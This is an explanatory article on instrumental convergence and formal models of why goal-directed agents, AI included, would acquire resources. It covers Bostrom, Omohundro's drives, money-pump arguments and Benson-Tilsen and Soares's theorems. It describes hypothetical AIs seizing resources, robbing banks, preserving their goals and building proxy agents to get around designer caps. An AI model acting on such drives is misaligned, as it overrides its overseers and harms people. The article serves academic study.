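# Formal models of why goal-directed agents acquire resources

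## The claim that most goals call for more resources

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things as means to those goals. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, whether a person, a company or an AI system. Resources are the standard example of something that all sorts of agents would pursue. A resource is anything an agent can hold that gives it more actions to choose from, such as energy, matter, money or computing power. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of advanced AI, because it seems to let people predict something about a machine's behavior without knowing its goals.

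Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an early illustration. He imagined a machine whose task was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. As *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) retells the story from a standard textbook, the machine might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs more efficiently. Minsky seems to have had more than one version. In a historical note in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), the engineer Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, recalls a conversation from around 1990 about a machine that tries to play perfect chess and might convert the resources of the universe into computers to do so. The story illustrates what a machine would have reason to do if more computing power made success more likely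 and nothing else counted. It was not a forecast about the Riemann hypothesis itself, which an AI-assisted proof settled in November 2026.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave the now-famous example of a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In his example, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Making paperclips has almost nothing in common with finding a mathematical proof, yet machines pursuing either goal begin by taking over the planet.

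### Means, ends and Bostrom's definition

A final goal is one an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. If a woman flies to San Francisco for her sister's birthday dinner, the dinner is her final goal and buying the plane ticket is an instrumental one. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates confusion between the two with a deliberately silly argument. It reasons that everyone on an airplane has bought a ticket, so people on airplanes must enjoy buying tickets, and a stranger who offers them another one will probably make a sale. The passengers actually bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere.

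In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations. He adds that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such values. His human example is filing tax returns, which people in modern societies do whatever they want out of life, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most of it. Resource acquisition is one of the five convergent values he lists, along with self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking and better technology.

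### How an agent in the models chooses

The last step of Bostrom's definition is from what would help an agent to what it will do, and that step requires a theory of choice. The formal models use a simple one, in which a utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The traveler might give 10 to arriving in time for the dinner, 6 to arriving the next day and 0 to not arriving at all.

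Flights are unreliable, so the traveler also has to consider how likely each outcome is. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. She gives arriving in time a utility of 10 and arriving the next day a utility of 6. A direct flight with a 90 percent chance of arriving in time and a 10 percent chance of arriving the next day has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. A connection through Denver with even odds of the same two outcomes has an expected utility of 8. An expected utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so if the traveler is one, and the utilities already account for the fare, she flies direct.

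An optimal strategy is one that scores at least as high on the agent's utility function as any other available strategy, and there may be several. If two airlines sell direct flights at the same hour and price, with the same record of delays, both tickets are optimal, and a traveler's utility function gives no basis for predicting which she will buy. Similarly, one optimal strategy might take every resource within reach while another leaves them alone. In that case, a proof that taking the resources is optimal does not establish that the agent will take them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify which optimal strategy their agent picks, and they study the whole set.

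### Three claims inside one definition

Bostrom's one-sentence definition combines two claims that the philosopher David Thorstad separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Arguments about AI catastrophe need the still stronger claim that the agents would pursue these things to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

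His example of the first gap is money. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but this doesn't mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law, and would not abandon them even for a large gain.

The bank example shows that Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization alone. It is a weaker objection to the paperclip machine, because Thorstad's reluctance comes from the other things he values, and the machine in Bostrom's story values only paperclips. Thorstad's utility function includes terms for the bank's customers and for the law, and his losses on those terms would outweigh the gain in cash. So the disagreement is about what the utility functions of actual AI systems will contain, and neither example can settle that.

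Even an agent with one goal and no scruples may not acquire a resource that would help it, because another option may be better. In another example from Arbital, a person who wants to get to San Francisco could pay one seller $20,000 for a plane ticket. That would help compared with staying at home, but somebody else sells a ticket for $400. To conclude that an agent will acquire resources, then, one has to believe that no plan without the acquisition does better. This is fairly plausible for something as general as "acquire resources", but much less plausible for a narrow strategy such as mining with pickaxes, where a cleverer method probably exists. Even a sound claim of this kind is about most goals and has exceptions. Someone who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for wood, even though most other utility functions would favor doing so.

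Goal Pursuit also doesn't specify how many resources an agent will pursue. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few rob banks. Hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not only because they expect to fail.

Bostrom's argument for acquiring the extreme amount depends on the agent's circumstances as well as its goals. He considers a superintelligence with no serious rivals and with mature technology, including self-replicating space probes. One successful probe could start the gradual colonization of a large part of the observable universe, so the whole expansion would require little more from the agent than the first launch. Extra resources would then be worth acquiring even if they helped very little. Bostrom extends this even to an agent that cares only about one small volume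 of space, such as the site of its home planet. It could use distant matter to build computers that calculate better uses of the home region, and to build defenses around it. He concedes that further acquisition may not be worthwhile for agents that lack such technology or that compete with others of similar power.

### A limit on utility is not a limit on appetite

Endless acquisition can result from a goal with a ceiling as well as from an open-ended one such as "as many paperclips as possible," so a ceiling does not guarantee safety. A goal is satiable if a finite amount of resources achieves it fully and more adds nothing. For example, someone who wants to mail one letter needs one stamp, and a second does nothing for that goal.

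A ceiling on utility is a different property. Let x be the amount of resources an agent holds and let its utility be

u(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + x).

An agent whose utility from x units of resources is x/(1 + x) has utility 0 with nothing, 0.5 with 1 unit, 0.9 with 9 units and 0.99 with 99 units. Utility stays below 1, so the function is bounded, but it always rises with more resources. One more unit adds 1/((1 + x)(2 + x)), which shrinks quickly but is never zero. The 10th unit adds about 0.009 and the 100th about 0.0001. The agent would therefore always prefer a little more if the extra were free.

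Modest-sounding goals can be insatiable, because an agent may always be able to raise its probability of success a little further. Arbital gives the example of a superintelligence that wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Its chance of success cannot exceed 1, but for any plan that achieves 0.999 there may be another that achieves 0.9999 by using the mass-energy of one more star for fortifications and repairs. In general, an agent will use every joule it can get if, for each plan open to it, there is a better plan that uses one joule more.

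Bostrom makes the same point with a goal that looks as limited as the letter and the stamp, which is to make 32 paperclips. Once the machine has made them, it cannot be perfectly certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Suppose it starts with a doubt of 1 percent and each round of tests halves the remaining doubt. After ten rounds the doubt is about one in 100,000, and an eleventh round would reduce it further. An expected utility maximizer would keep testing, and keep collecting resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. Minsky's mathematical machine could likewise keep checking its proof after finding it. A person mailing a letter stops checking because walking back to the mailbox is a nuisance. Bostrom similarly says that unlimited acquisition follows if it has no relevant drawback for the agent.

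### Why people wanted formal models

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, from the requirements for an agent's preferences to be consistent, that most highly capable AI systems would have incentives to amass resources. Bostrom built on that work, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to give both men's arguments a mathematical basis. They warn that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who finds the argument obvious, and some readers did find it close to self-evident.

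Others thought the claim plainly wrong. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, objected that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, which is only the ability to find means to a goal that comes from elsewhere. Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, held that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive, and that computers do not mind being switched off. These objections mostly miss the convergence argument, which assumes neither a lust for power nor a fear of death. Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He argues that a machine built to make paperclips would take over the Earth because its resources would help it make more paperclips.

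Other critics disputed the argument's claim about means, which is open to attack. Benson-Tilsen and Soares collect several of these objections. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that ethics is an "attractor in the space of intelligent behavior," meaning that capable minds would tend toward it because cooperation and trade are useful for most goals. J. Storrs Hall had made a similar case the year before, based on the gains from trade. Frank Tipler thought resources so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. These critics can accept that resources are useful and still claim that taking them from people is a worse plan than some alternative. Whether that is true depends on what an agent would gain and lose under each plan. Such comparisons are hard to make in words, which is a good reason to write the assumptions down and calculate. Thorstad says more bluntly that theorists went looking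 for theorems because the informal arguments had failed to persuade.

If each unit of resources reduces the agent's utility by a fixed amount c, an agent with the bounded utility function from before maximizes 1 − 1/(1 + x) − cx. The marginal benefit of resources is 1/(1 + x)², and the agent stops acquiring them when this falls to c. It stops at 99 units if c is 0.0001, at 1 unit if c is 0.25, and never if c is 0. The goal is the same in all three cases and is not satiable in any of them. So within this model, the conclusion that the agent takes everything depends on c being 0, and someone who wants to reject the conclusion can dispute that premise.

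The algebra cannot establish whether the premise is true. It does not show what resources a real machine would need to take a power station from the people who run it, or whether the machine's preferences resemble u(x). Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their results bear out Omohundro and Bostrom "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality." Thorstad questions a more basic assumption, since it is not obvious that AI systems have goals and optimize for them at all.

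## Omohundro's argument from consistent preferences

Omohundro argued for the assumption that Thorstad questions. He reasoned that any AI able to redesign itself would become an optimizer, whether it began as a neural network, a theorem prover or the product of an evolutionary algorithm. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) gives the full argument. He summarized it that September in a talk at a San Francisco conference, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007).

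Omohundro argues that inconsistent preferences make an agent waste resources, and that an agent able to modify itself will notice the waste and remove the inconsistency. Once it has removed all such inconsistencies, it acts like an expected utility maximizer. Everything it then does, including calculation, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). More of these would let it do better by its own standards, so it has reason to acquire them.

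### The money pump

The argument builds on a result from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality chooses as an expected utility maximizer would. Omohundro granted that an AI produced by a complicated process might not obey such axioms. He thought it more convincing to show that an agent loses something by breaking them. So he looked for what he called vulnerabilities, situations in which an agent uses up resources and gets nothing it values in return.

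Omohundro's simplest case is a circular preference. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than in Palo Alto, in Berkeley than in San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than in Berkeley will keep driving around the Bay Area, spending time and fuel.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to trade an item for one it prefers. It starts with C and 9 units. A trader offers it B for C and one unit, then A for B and one unit, then C for A and one unit. The agent accepts all three trades and has C again, but only 6 units. After two more rounds it has C and no money, even though it preferred the item it received in every trade to the one it gave up. Philosophers call this a money pump.

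No utility function can describe this agent, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself. Reversing any one of the three preferences ends the cycle. If the agent comes to rank A above C, for example, it will pay two units to get from C to A and then stop trading. This version of the pump also assumes that the agent judges each trade separately, without looking ahead to later ones.

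Inconsistent beliefs expose an agent to similar losses. If it thinks rain and no rain tomorrow each have a probability of 0.6, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It will have spent $1.20 and will collect $1 whether or not it rains.

Omohundro expects an AI to repair such flaws because, unlike evolution, it can examine its own design and look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. When he was younger, a male bird mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Natural selection would remove that habit if birds lived among bumpers for long enough, but it works only on situations that actually come up. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, he adds that the system will eliminate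 its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. Much of the later dispute is about that condition.

### From consistency to resources

Consistency restricts how an agent's preferences fit together but not what they are. An agent that ranks holding no resources first, one unit second and two units third is consistent. Nobody can exploit it by leading it through a cycle of trades, and it will not acquire any resources.

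So the resource step needs a further premise, that more resources would serve the agent's goals. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro predicts a push for resources only in agents for which this is true. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) claims that it is true for most goals, because most goals take physical and computational resources and a larger supply usually allows a better outcome. Even the first step relies on this premise, since losing 9 units leaves an agent worse off only if it has some use for them.

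Let V(r) be the highest expected utility an agent can reach with resources r. If the agent can leave a surplus unused and doesn't mind having it, V never falls as r rises, because every plan available with fewer resources is still available. But the agent has reason to acquire another unit only if V(r + 1) − V(r) exceeds the utility it gives up in getting that unit.

Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot that values only winning as many games as possible against good players. Extra computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so the robot has reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has reason to build a spaceship, since most resources are in space. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008), Omohundro concludes more generally that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful.

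The condition fails for several other kinds of goal. V is flat for an agent that is indifferent among all outcomes. For a satiable goal, such as mailing one letter, V is flat once the agent has the stamp. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible. A bigger stock would be useless to it, and any energy it spent getting one would count against its goal. The same entry describes two AIs with identical goals, where the weaker may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can control the universe. Resources help with the weaker AI's goal, but they help more when the stronger AI has them.

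Omohundro said that designers could give a system a goal with a built-in cap on resource use, but that the system would always feel some pressure to get more. Taken literally, this is wrong, because an agent that loses utility whenever it holds more than 10 units does not want an eleventh. The warning makes more sense for a cap that measures the wrong thing. In the 2008 talk, he imagines designers giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code, and the system building proxy agents to run the changed code instead. A system with a cap on what it holds could likewise get proxies to hold anything above the cap.

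Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, by analogy with human ones, meaning that an agent will act on them unless its goals contain an explicit reason not to. The 2007 paper lists four: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Using resources more efficiently can substitute for acquiring more. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, an agent has divided a resource well when the last unit given to each of its parts adds the same expected utility. Suppose one more hour of computing would win the chess robot 5 more games if spent searching for moves, while its last hour of studying openings wins it only 2. Moving that hour to search gains 3 games without taking anything from anyone. Once the two rates are equal, moving hours no longer helps, and the common rate is what an hour taken from someone else would be worth.

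Omohundro's argument does not determine how an agent will get resources that belong to others. He mentions trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as possible methods. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends mainly on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with that of attacking, allowing for the chance that the attack fails.

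Suppose an agent can keep 9 units by cooperating, or can attack and end up with 99 units if it wins and none if it loses. If its utility is the number of units, it attacks when its chance of winning is above 9/99, or about 9 percent. If its utility is x/(1 + x), cooperation is worth 0.9 and victory 0.99, so it attacks only when its chance is above about 91 percent. Both agents always want more, but the first is far more dangerous. Shulman suggests that if nobody can build reliably safe AI, people could still build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and could make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. Omohundro proposed a related idea called energy encryption, in which a weak system scrambles its stored energy so that only it can use it. A stronger system then does better to trade for the energy than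 to seize it.

### Whether avoiding exploitation makes an agent a maximizer

Other critics reject an earlier step, the claim that an agent with no vulnerabilities must be an expected utility maximizer. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the four axioms that the theorem needs. They apply to prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
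- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third prospect.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a sure B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

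The circular agent violates transitivity, so its losses support only that one of the four axioms. Bales reports that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest thing is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of C, whether it is 10 percent, 0.01 percent or smaller. The agent gets what it pays for each time, so it does not suffer a guaranteed loss, though its choices may look foolish.

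Completeness is more contested. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose 2023 argument Bales discusses, pointed to agents with gaps in their preferences. For example, a woman with job offers in Lisbon and Oslo might prefer neither. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra $100 a year in Lisbon would make her prefer that job. If she still has no preference with the extra $100, she has a gap, and no pair of utilities can represent her attitude, because equal utilities would mean that the extra money made her prefer Lisbon.

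Her preferences allow someone to money-pump her, but they don't force her to make either swap. She could give up the Lisbon offer for the Oslo one, since she doesn't prefer Lisbon, and then give up Oslo for the Lisbon job at $100 less, since she doesn't prefer Oslo to that either. She would end up with a worse version of her first offer. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule she keeps the Oslo job. The rule never makes her act against a preference, since she did not prefer the lower-paid Lisbon job to Oslo. It protects her from pumps of this kind, though she is still not an expected utility maximizer. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk a needless loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the axioms as premises, and money-pump arguments for them rely on further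 assumptions about how the agent will choose.

Bales suspects that the pump against gaps succeeds for his purpose of modelling how an AI behaves, though he does not develop the point. The suspicion has some merit, because once the woman has taken Oslo over Lisbon and refused the poorer Lisbon job, an observer can explain both choices by giving Oslo the higher utility. But if she had begun with the Oslo offer, she could have swapped it for the poorer Lisbon job without breaking her rule, and the observer would have had to give that job the higher utility. A utility function can therefore fit her choices afterwards, but no single function predicts them for every order of offers.

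Bales also questions whether an AI would bother to make itself unexploitable. A weakness that nobody exploits does no harm, and running a money pump requires someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the goods to trade. People mostly exploit one another in other ways, such as fraud or threats, which consistent preferences don't protect against. He notes that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three options Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X, so the board has circular preferences although every member is consistent. Presumably this does boards little harm, or majority voting has benefits that make up for it. The comparison is loose because Omohundro's AI, unlike a board, can rewrite its own mind.

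Repairing inconsistent preferences also has drawbacks. Exact maximization is computationally intractable for an agent that represents the world in fine detail, and effort spent on consistency can't go to other tasks, such as understanding financial markets. Bales's most interesting case is an agent with circular preferences that is building its own successor. To make the successor consistent, the agent has to leave out one of its present preferences. If the successor ranks A above C, it will pay to swap C for A, which the original agent regards as paying to be worse off. This complicates Omohundro's argument, because he also argues that agents will protect their current goals against change. The circular agent would save money by changing its preferences but also has a reason to keep them, and Omohundro does not establish which reason is stronger.

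### Settling for a rough maximizer

The best reply to these objections is to make a weaker claim. Bales thinks pressure against exploitation will probably push advanced AI closer to expected utility maximization than it would otherwise be, especially in situations that the AI meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This is compatible with Omohundro's later wording in the 2013 article, which describes rational systems as an attracting surface that self-improving systems approach as they gain resources. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems move toward rationality in this way.

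Recent theorists have mostly stopped claiming that the money pump argument proves maximization. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts maximization as the standard account of instrumental rationality, but he calls it a substantive assumption and is skeptical of attempts to derive it from sure losses.

Even a full proof would not have predicted much, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Although the agent looks like the victim of a money pump, it could be maximizing utility if it values a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. To rule out explanations like this, a theorist has to know something about the agent's goals. Showing that the agent will seek resources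 requires the same kind of knowledge. Bales gives the example of an agent that gets one unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. He thinks it plausible that such broad goals would lead agents to seek resources.

An agent with gaps in its preferences probably needs only rough goal-directedness to acquire resources. A woman with a gap in her preferences between two job offers would still accept an extra $100 in either job. In general, an agent with gaps will take resources that help with something it wants when it can do so without giving up anything it cares about.

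The difference appears when acquiring a resource has a drawback. Suppose an AI could take over a power station, which would advance its main goal, but it also cares about the town that would lose its electricity. If its preferences are complete, then for any amount of power the station might supply, it prefers taking the station, prefers leaving it alone, or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent at some amount, a little more power would make it prefer taking the station. An AI with a gap in its preferences may have no preference either way over a wide range of amounts, and within that range its preferences do not determine whether it takes the station.

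## The model of a universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave such gaps out of their model. They assume the maximizer that Omohundro tried to derive, an agent that has a complete utility function and always carries out a plan that maximizes it. They then study what the agent does in a part of the world it cares nothing about, like the town in the case of an AI with no concern for the townspeople. They presented the model as a poster at a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics, and they credit its core idea to Benya Fallenstein. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on a different model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and Thorstad names Benson-Tilsen and Soares's paper as the exception.

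Benson-Tilsen and Soares use chess to answer the objection that nobody can predict a mind far more capable than a human one. Someone playing a much stronger program can't foresee its moves but can be confident that it will win. The theorems likewise don't specify the details of the agent's plan, but describe what some or all of its best plans have in common.

### Regions, actions and resources

The universe in the model consists of a finite number of regions, and time passes in steps. At each step, every region is in one of finitely many states. The agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state fully determine its next state.

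Suppose an agent wants a bridge over a river and is indifferent to a nearby hill that contains good stone. The river is one region and the hill is another. The agent's starting resources are a cart and a load of timber.

At step t the agent holds a set of resources R(t). It assigns some of them to regions and leaves the rest idle, and it can't assign one item to two regions at once. The actions open to it in a region depend on what it has assigned there, so it can't haul stone from the hill without sending the cart. Doing nothing is always possible and takes no resources. Each region then returns a set of resources, which depends on what the agent put in, what it did and the state of the region. The agent's stock at the next step is whatever it left idle plus whatever the regions returned:

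R(t + 1) = idle(t) ∪ G₁(t) ∪ G₂(t) ∪ … ∪ Gₙ(t),

where Gᵢ(t) is the set that region i returns.

Resources can include techniques as well as raw materials. For example, a method of smelting iron can be a resource that the agent must have before it can turn ore into metal. The model can represent space travel by making every action in a distant region useless until the agent has obtained and used up certain resources.

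A strategy is a complete list of actions and assignments, ending with a step at which the agent halts everywhere. It is feasible if the agent has the items that each step calls for. The utility function gives each region's state a number and adds up the numbers for the state in which the universe ends:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent chooses a feasible strategy with the highest U. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. It then acts in that region only to get resources for use elsewhere.

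This model makes some strong assumptions. Only the final state counts, so an agent that razed a town and rebuilt it exactly before the last step would lose no utility. Delay and effort don't matter unless they use up resources. Utility doesn't depend on the resources the agent holds, and the agent can leave resources unused, so having more never makes it worse off. Regions also affect one another only through the agent's resources. Dust from the quarry can't drift to the river, and people on the hill can't come down and block the bridge. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this separation to describe an agent that values a region purely as a means. They grant that it isn't entirely realistic, since physics has no built-in boundaries between regions.

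### Cheap lunches

To compare what goes into a region with what comes out, let X be the set of items that the agent assigns to region i at some step, and let G be the set it gets back from that region.

- Null action: G ⊆ X, so nothing comes out that did not go in. Building a footbridge uses up the timber and returns nothing, so it is null.
- Resource-preserving action: G ⊇ X, so everything that went in comes out again. Fetching stone takes {cart} and returns {cart, stone}, so it preserves resources. It is also non-null, because the stone is new.
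- Cheap lunch: a plan for region i alone that the agent can carry out with a series of supplies P(0), P(1) and so on, in which every action preserves resources and at least one is non-null. The trip to the quarry is a cheap lunch for the cart.
- Free lunch: a cheap lunch for which every P(t) is empty. Picking up loose stone by hand would be one.
- Compatibility: a cheap lunch in region i is compatible with a strategy for the whole universe if it uses only items that the strategy leaves idle or assigns to region i. In symbols, P(t) ⊆ R(t) − ⋃Rⱼ(t) at every step t, where Rⱼ(t) is what region j receives and the union covers every region except i. The trip to the quarry is compatible with any building plan that doesn't need the cart elsewhere at that step.

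Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a cheap lunch as a plan that uses up no resources permanently. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first and returns it later. But this example doesn't meet their own definition. Suppose that making a panel uses up a charged battery, and that the panel supplies a charged battery five steps later. At the first step the agent puts in {battery} and gets back {panel}. That action doesn't preserve resources, so the plan isn't a cheap lunch, however much energy the panel collects afterwards.

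The mismatch matters because the first proof relies on the requirement that every step preserve resources. Suppose the agent's plan for the river leaves the battery idle at first and uses it at step 3. Without the requirement, the panel plan would pass the compatibility test, since it takes the battery only when the battery is idle. The agent would then reach step 3 without a battery and have to abandon its plan for the river. One repair is to require the river plan to leave the battery idle until the panel plan has replaced it.

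### Some best plan takes the resources

Lemma 1 applies when a feasible strategy b takes only null actions in region i and a cheap lunch in that region is compatible with b. The agent can then replace b's actions in region i with the lunch, change nothing elsewhere, and still have a feasible strategy. If the agent is indifferent to region i, the new strategy has the same utility as b.

The proof establishes that the agent never runs short of resources by showing that its stock under the new strategy, Q(t), always contains everything in its stock under b, R(t).

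1. At the start the two stocks are the same.
2. Suppose the claim holds at step t. Both strategies assign the same items to the other regions and do the same things there, so those regions return the same items.
3. Under b, nothing new comes out of region i. At step t + 1 the agent therefore has at most what the other regions returned, plus the items that it had not assigned to them.
4. Under the new strategy, the lunch borrows some of those unassigned items and returns all of them, perhaps with extras. The agent therefore has at least as much at step t + 1 as it would have had under b.

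So the agent can supply the other regions exactly as before, and compatibility means that the lunch's own supplies are available when needed. The other regions end in the same states as under b. Region i may end in a different state, but this does not matter to an agent that is indifferent to that region.

Theorem 1 states that if the agent is indifferent to region i, and some optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch there, then some optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region i. Either the first strategy already takes one, or adding the lunch gives another strategy with the same utility, which must also be optimal. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy because it uses nothing that any strategy needs. So if region i contains a free lunch, the conclusion holds for every agent that is indifferent to the region, whatever it wants elsewhere.

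The theorem shows that some optimal strategy takes resources, but leaving them alone may be equally good. Suppose the agent wants only a footbridge and has the timber for it. Stone would neither help nor harm it, so quarrying the hill and leaving it alone are both optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares correctly conclude that it may be very difficult to rule out that the agent will take something, but this is much weaker than predicting that it will. If this agent gave an untouched hill even a millionth of a unit of utility, every optimal strategy would leave the hill alone.

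### When every best plan takes them

Theorem 2 replaces the tie with a strict preference. Let u be the highest utility that the agent can get from the other regions using only its starting resources and whatever those regions provide. Suppose that some plan for the other regions yields more than u but needs extra resources, and that a compatible cheap lunch in region i supplies them in time. If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy then includes a non-null action there.

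In the bridge example, let a timber footbridge be worth 6 and a stone bridge 10. The agent can't build in stone without the hill, so u is 6. The trip to the quarry makes 10 possible, so every optimal strategy takes something from the hill.

The proof combines the lunch with the better plan. The combination is feasible because the lunch returns whatever it borrows and delivers the extra items on time. It is worth more than u + k, where k is the constant utility that the agent gives region i. Any strategy with only null actions in region i gets nothing new from that region, so the agent could carry out the rest of the strategy without it. The rest is therefore worth at most u, and the whole strategy is worth at most u + k. The combination is worth more, so the strategy isn't optimal.

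The part of the proof about null strategies doesn't use cheap lunches, which matter only because they guarantee that the combination is feasible. Any other feasible strategy worth more than u + k would lead to the same conclusion, including one that spends energy on solar panels and gets it back in time to use it. The poor fit between the panels and the definition is therefore a problem for Theorem 1 but hardly for the idea behind Theorem 2.

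Theorem 2 is narrower than Benson-Tilsen and Soares's description of it. They write that rational agents will "tend to seize all available resources" and that an indifferent agent will strip a region whenever doing so yields a net gain. They prove only that every best plan obtains at least one new item from the region. Taking a single cartload of stone is enough, and so is buying the stone, since an action that takes {gold} and returns {stone} is non-null. In the Bit Universe, the paper's toy example, the agent does use up nearly everything, but that depends on the goal and energy source Benson-Tilsen and Soares chose for it.

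Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, changes the theorems when restating them. He adds up utility over every time step, whereas the original counts only the final state. His version of Theorem 2 also requires that adding the lunch raise total utility while the agent's strategy for the other regions stays fixed. This condition can never be met, because the other regions go through the same states as before and the agent is indifferent to the region where it has the lunch. In the original, the agent gains by changing its plan elsewhere and building in stone instead of timber.

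### An agent that cares a little

Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that is not quite indifferent to region i. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of region i. If the better plan for the other regions has a utility greater than u + Δ, and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, every optimal strategy still takes a non-null action in region i.

The proof considers the worst case, in which the lunch leaves region i in its worst state, with utility m. Even then, the combined strategy is worth more than u + Δ + m. Since Δ + m is the utility of the region's best state, this is more than the agent could get by taking nothing from the region, even if the region ended in that state.

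Suppose the agent gives an intact hill a utility of 3 and a ruined one 0. Then u + Δ is 9, the stone bridge is worth 10, and the agent takes stone even if that ruins the hill. If it gives the intact hill 5 instead, u + Δ is 11 and the condition fails. When the only way to get the stone is to ruin the hill, this agent builds the footbridge, for a total utility of 11 instead of 10.

An agent may take resources even when the condition fails. If one cartload of stone is enough for the bridge and lowers the hill's value only from 5 to 4, the agent takes it, for a total value of 14. The theorem compares the gain elsewhere with the worst that could happen to the region, while the agent compares it with the damage it would actually do. Moderate care for a region can therefore prevent the agent from ruining it but still let the agent take some of its resources. Whether it prevents ruin depends on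 how much the agent could gain elsewhere, which the agent's designer may not know in advance.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Theorem 3 a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis. They say that if some actions produce more resources than they consume, and those resources make other actions possible, then most agents will have a strong incentive to take those actions. But the theorems don't show that this is true of most agents. They apply to any utility function that meets their conditions, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares have no way of counting how many do.

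### Leaving humans alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply these results to a universe in which humans live in one of the regions. They conclude that a powerful agent won't leave people alone unless its utility function gives weight to the state of the region where they live. An indifferent agent would leave them alone only if taking the region's resources used up more than it yielded, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares find implausible. Each square meter of land on Earth receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, or roughly 3 kilowatt-hours, and the average square meter holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter.

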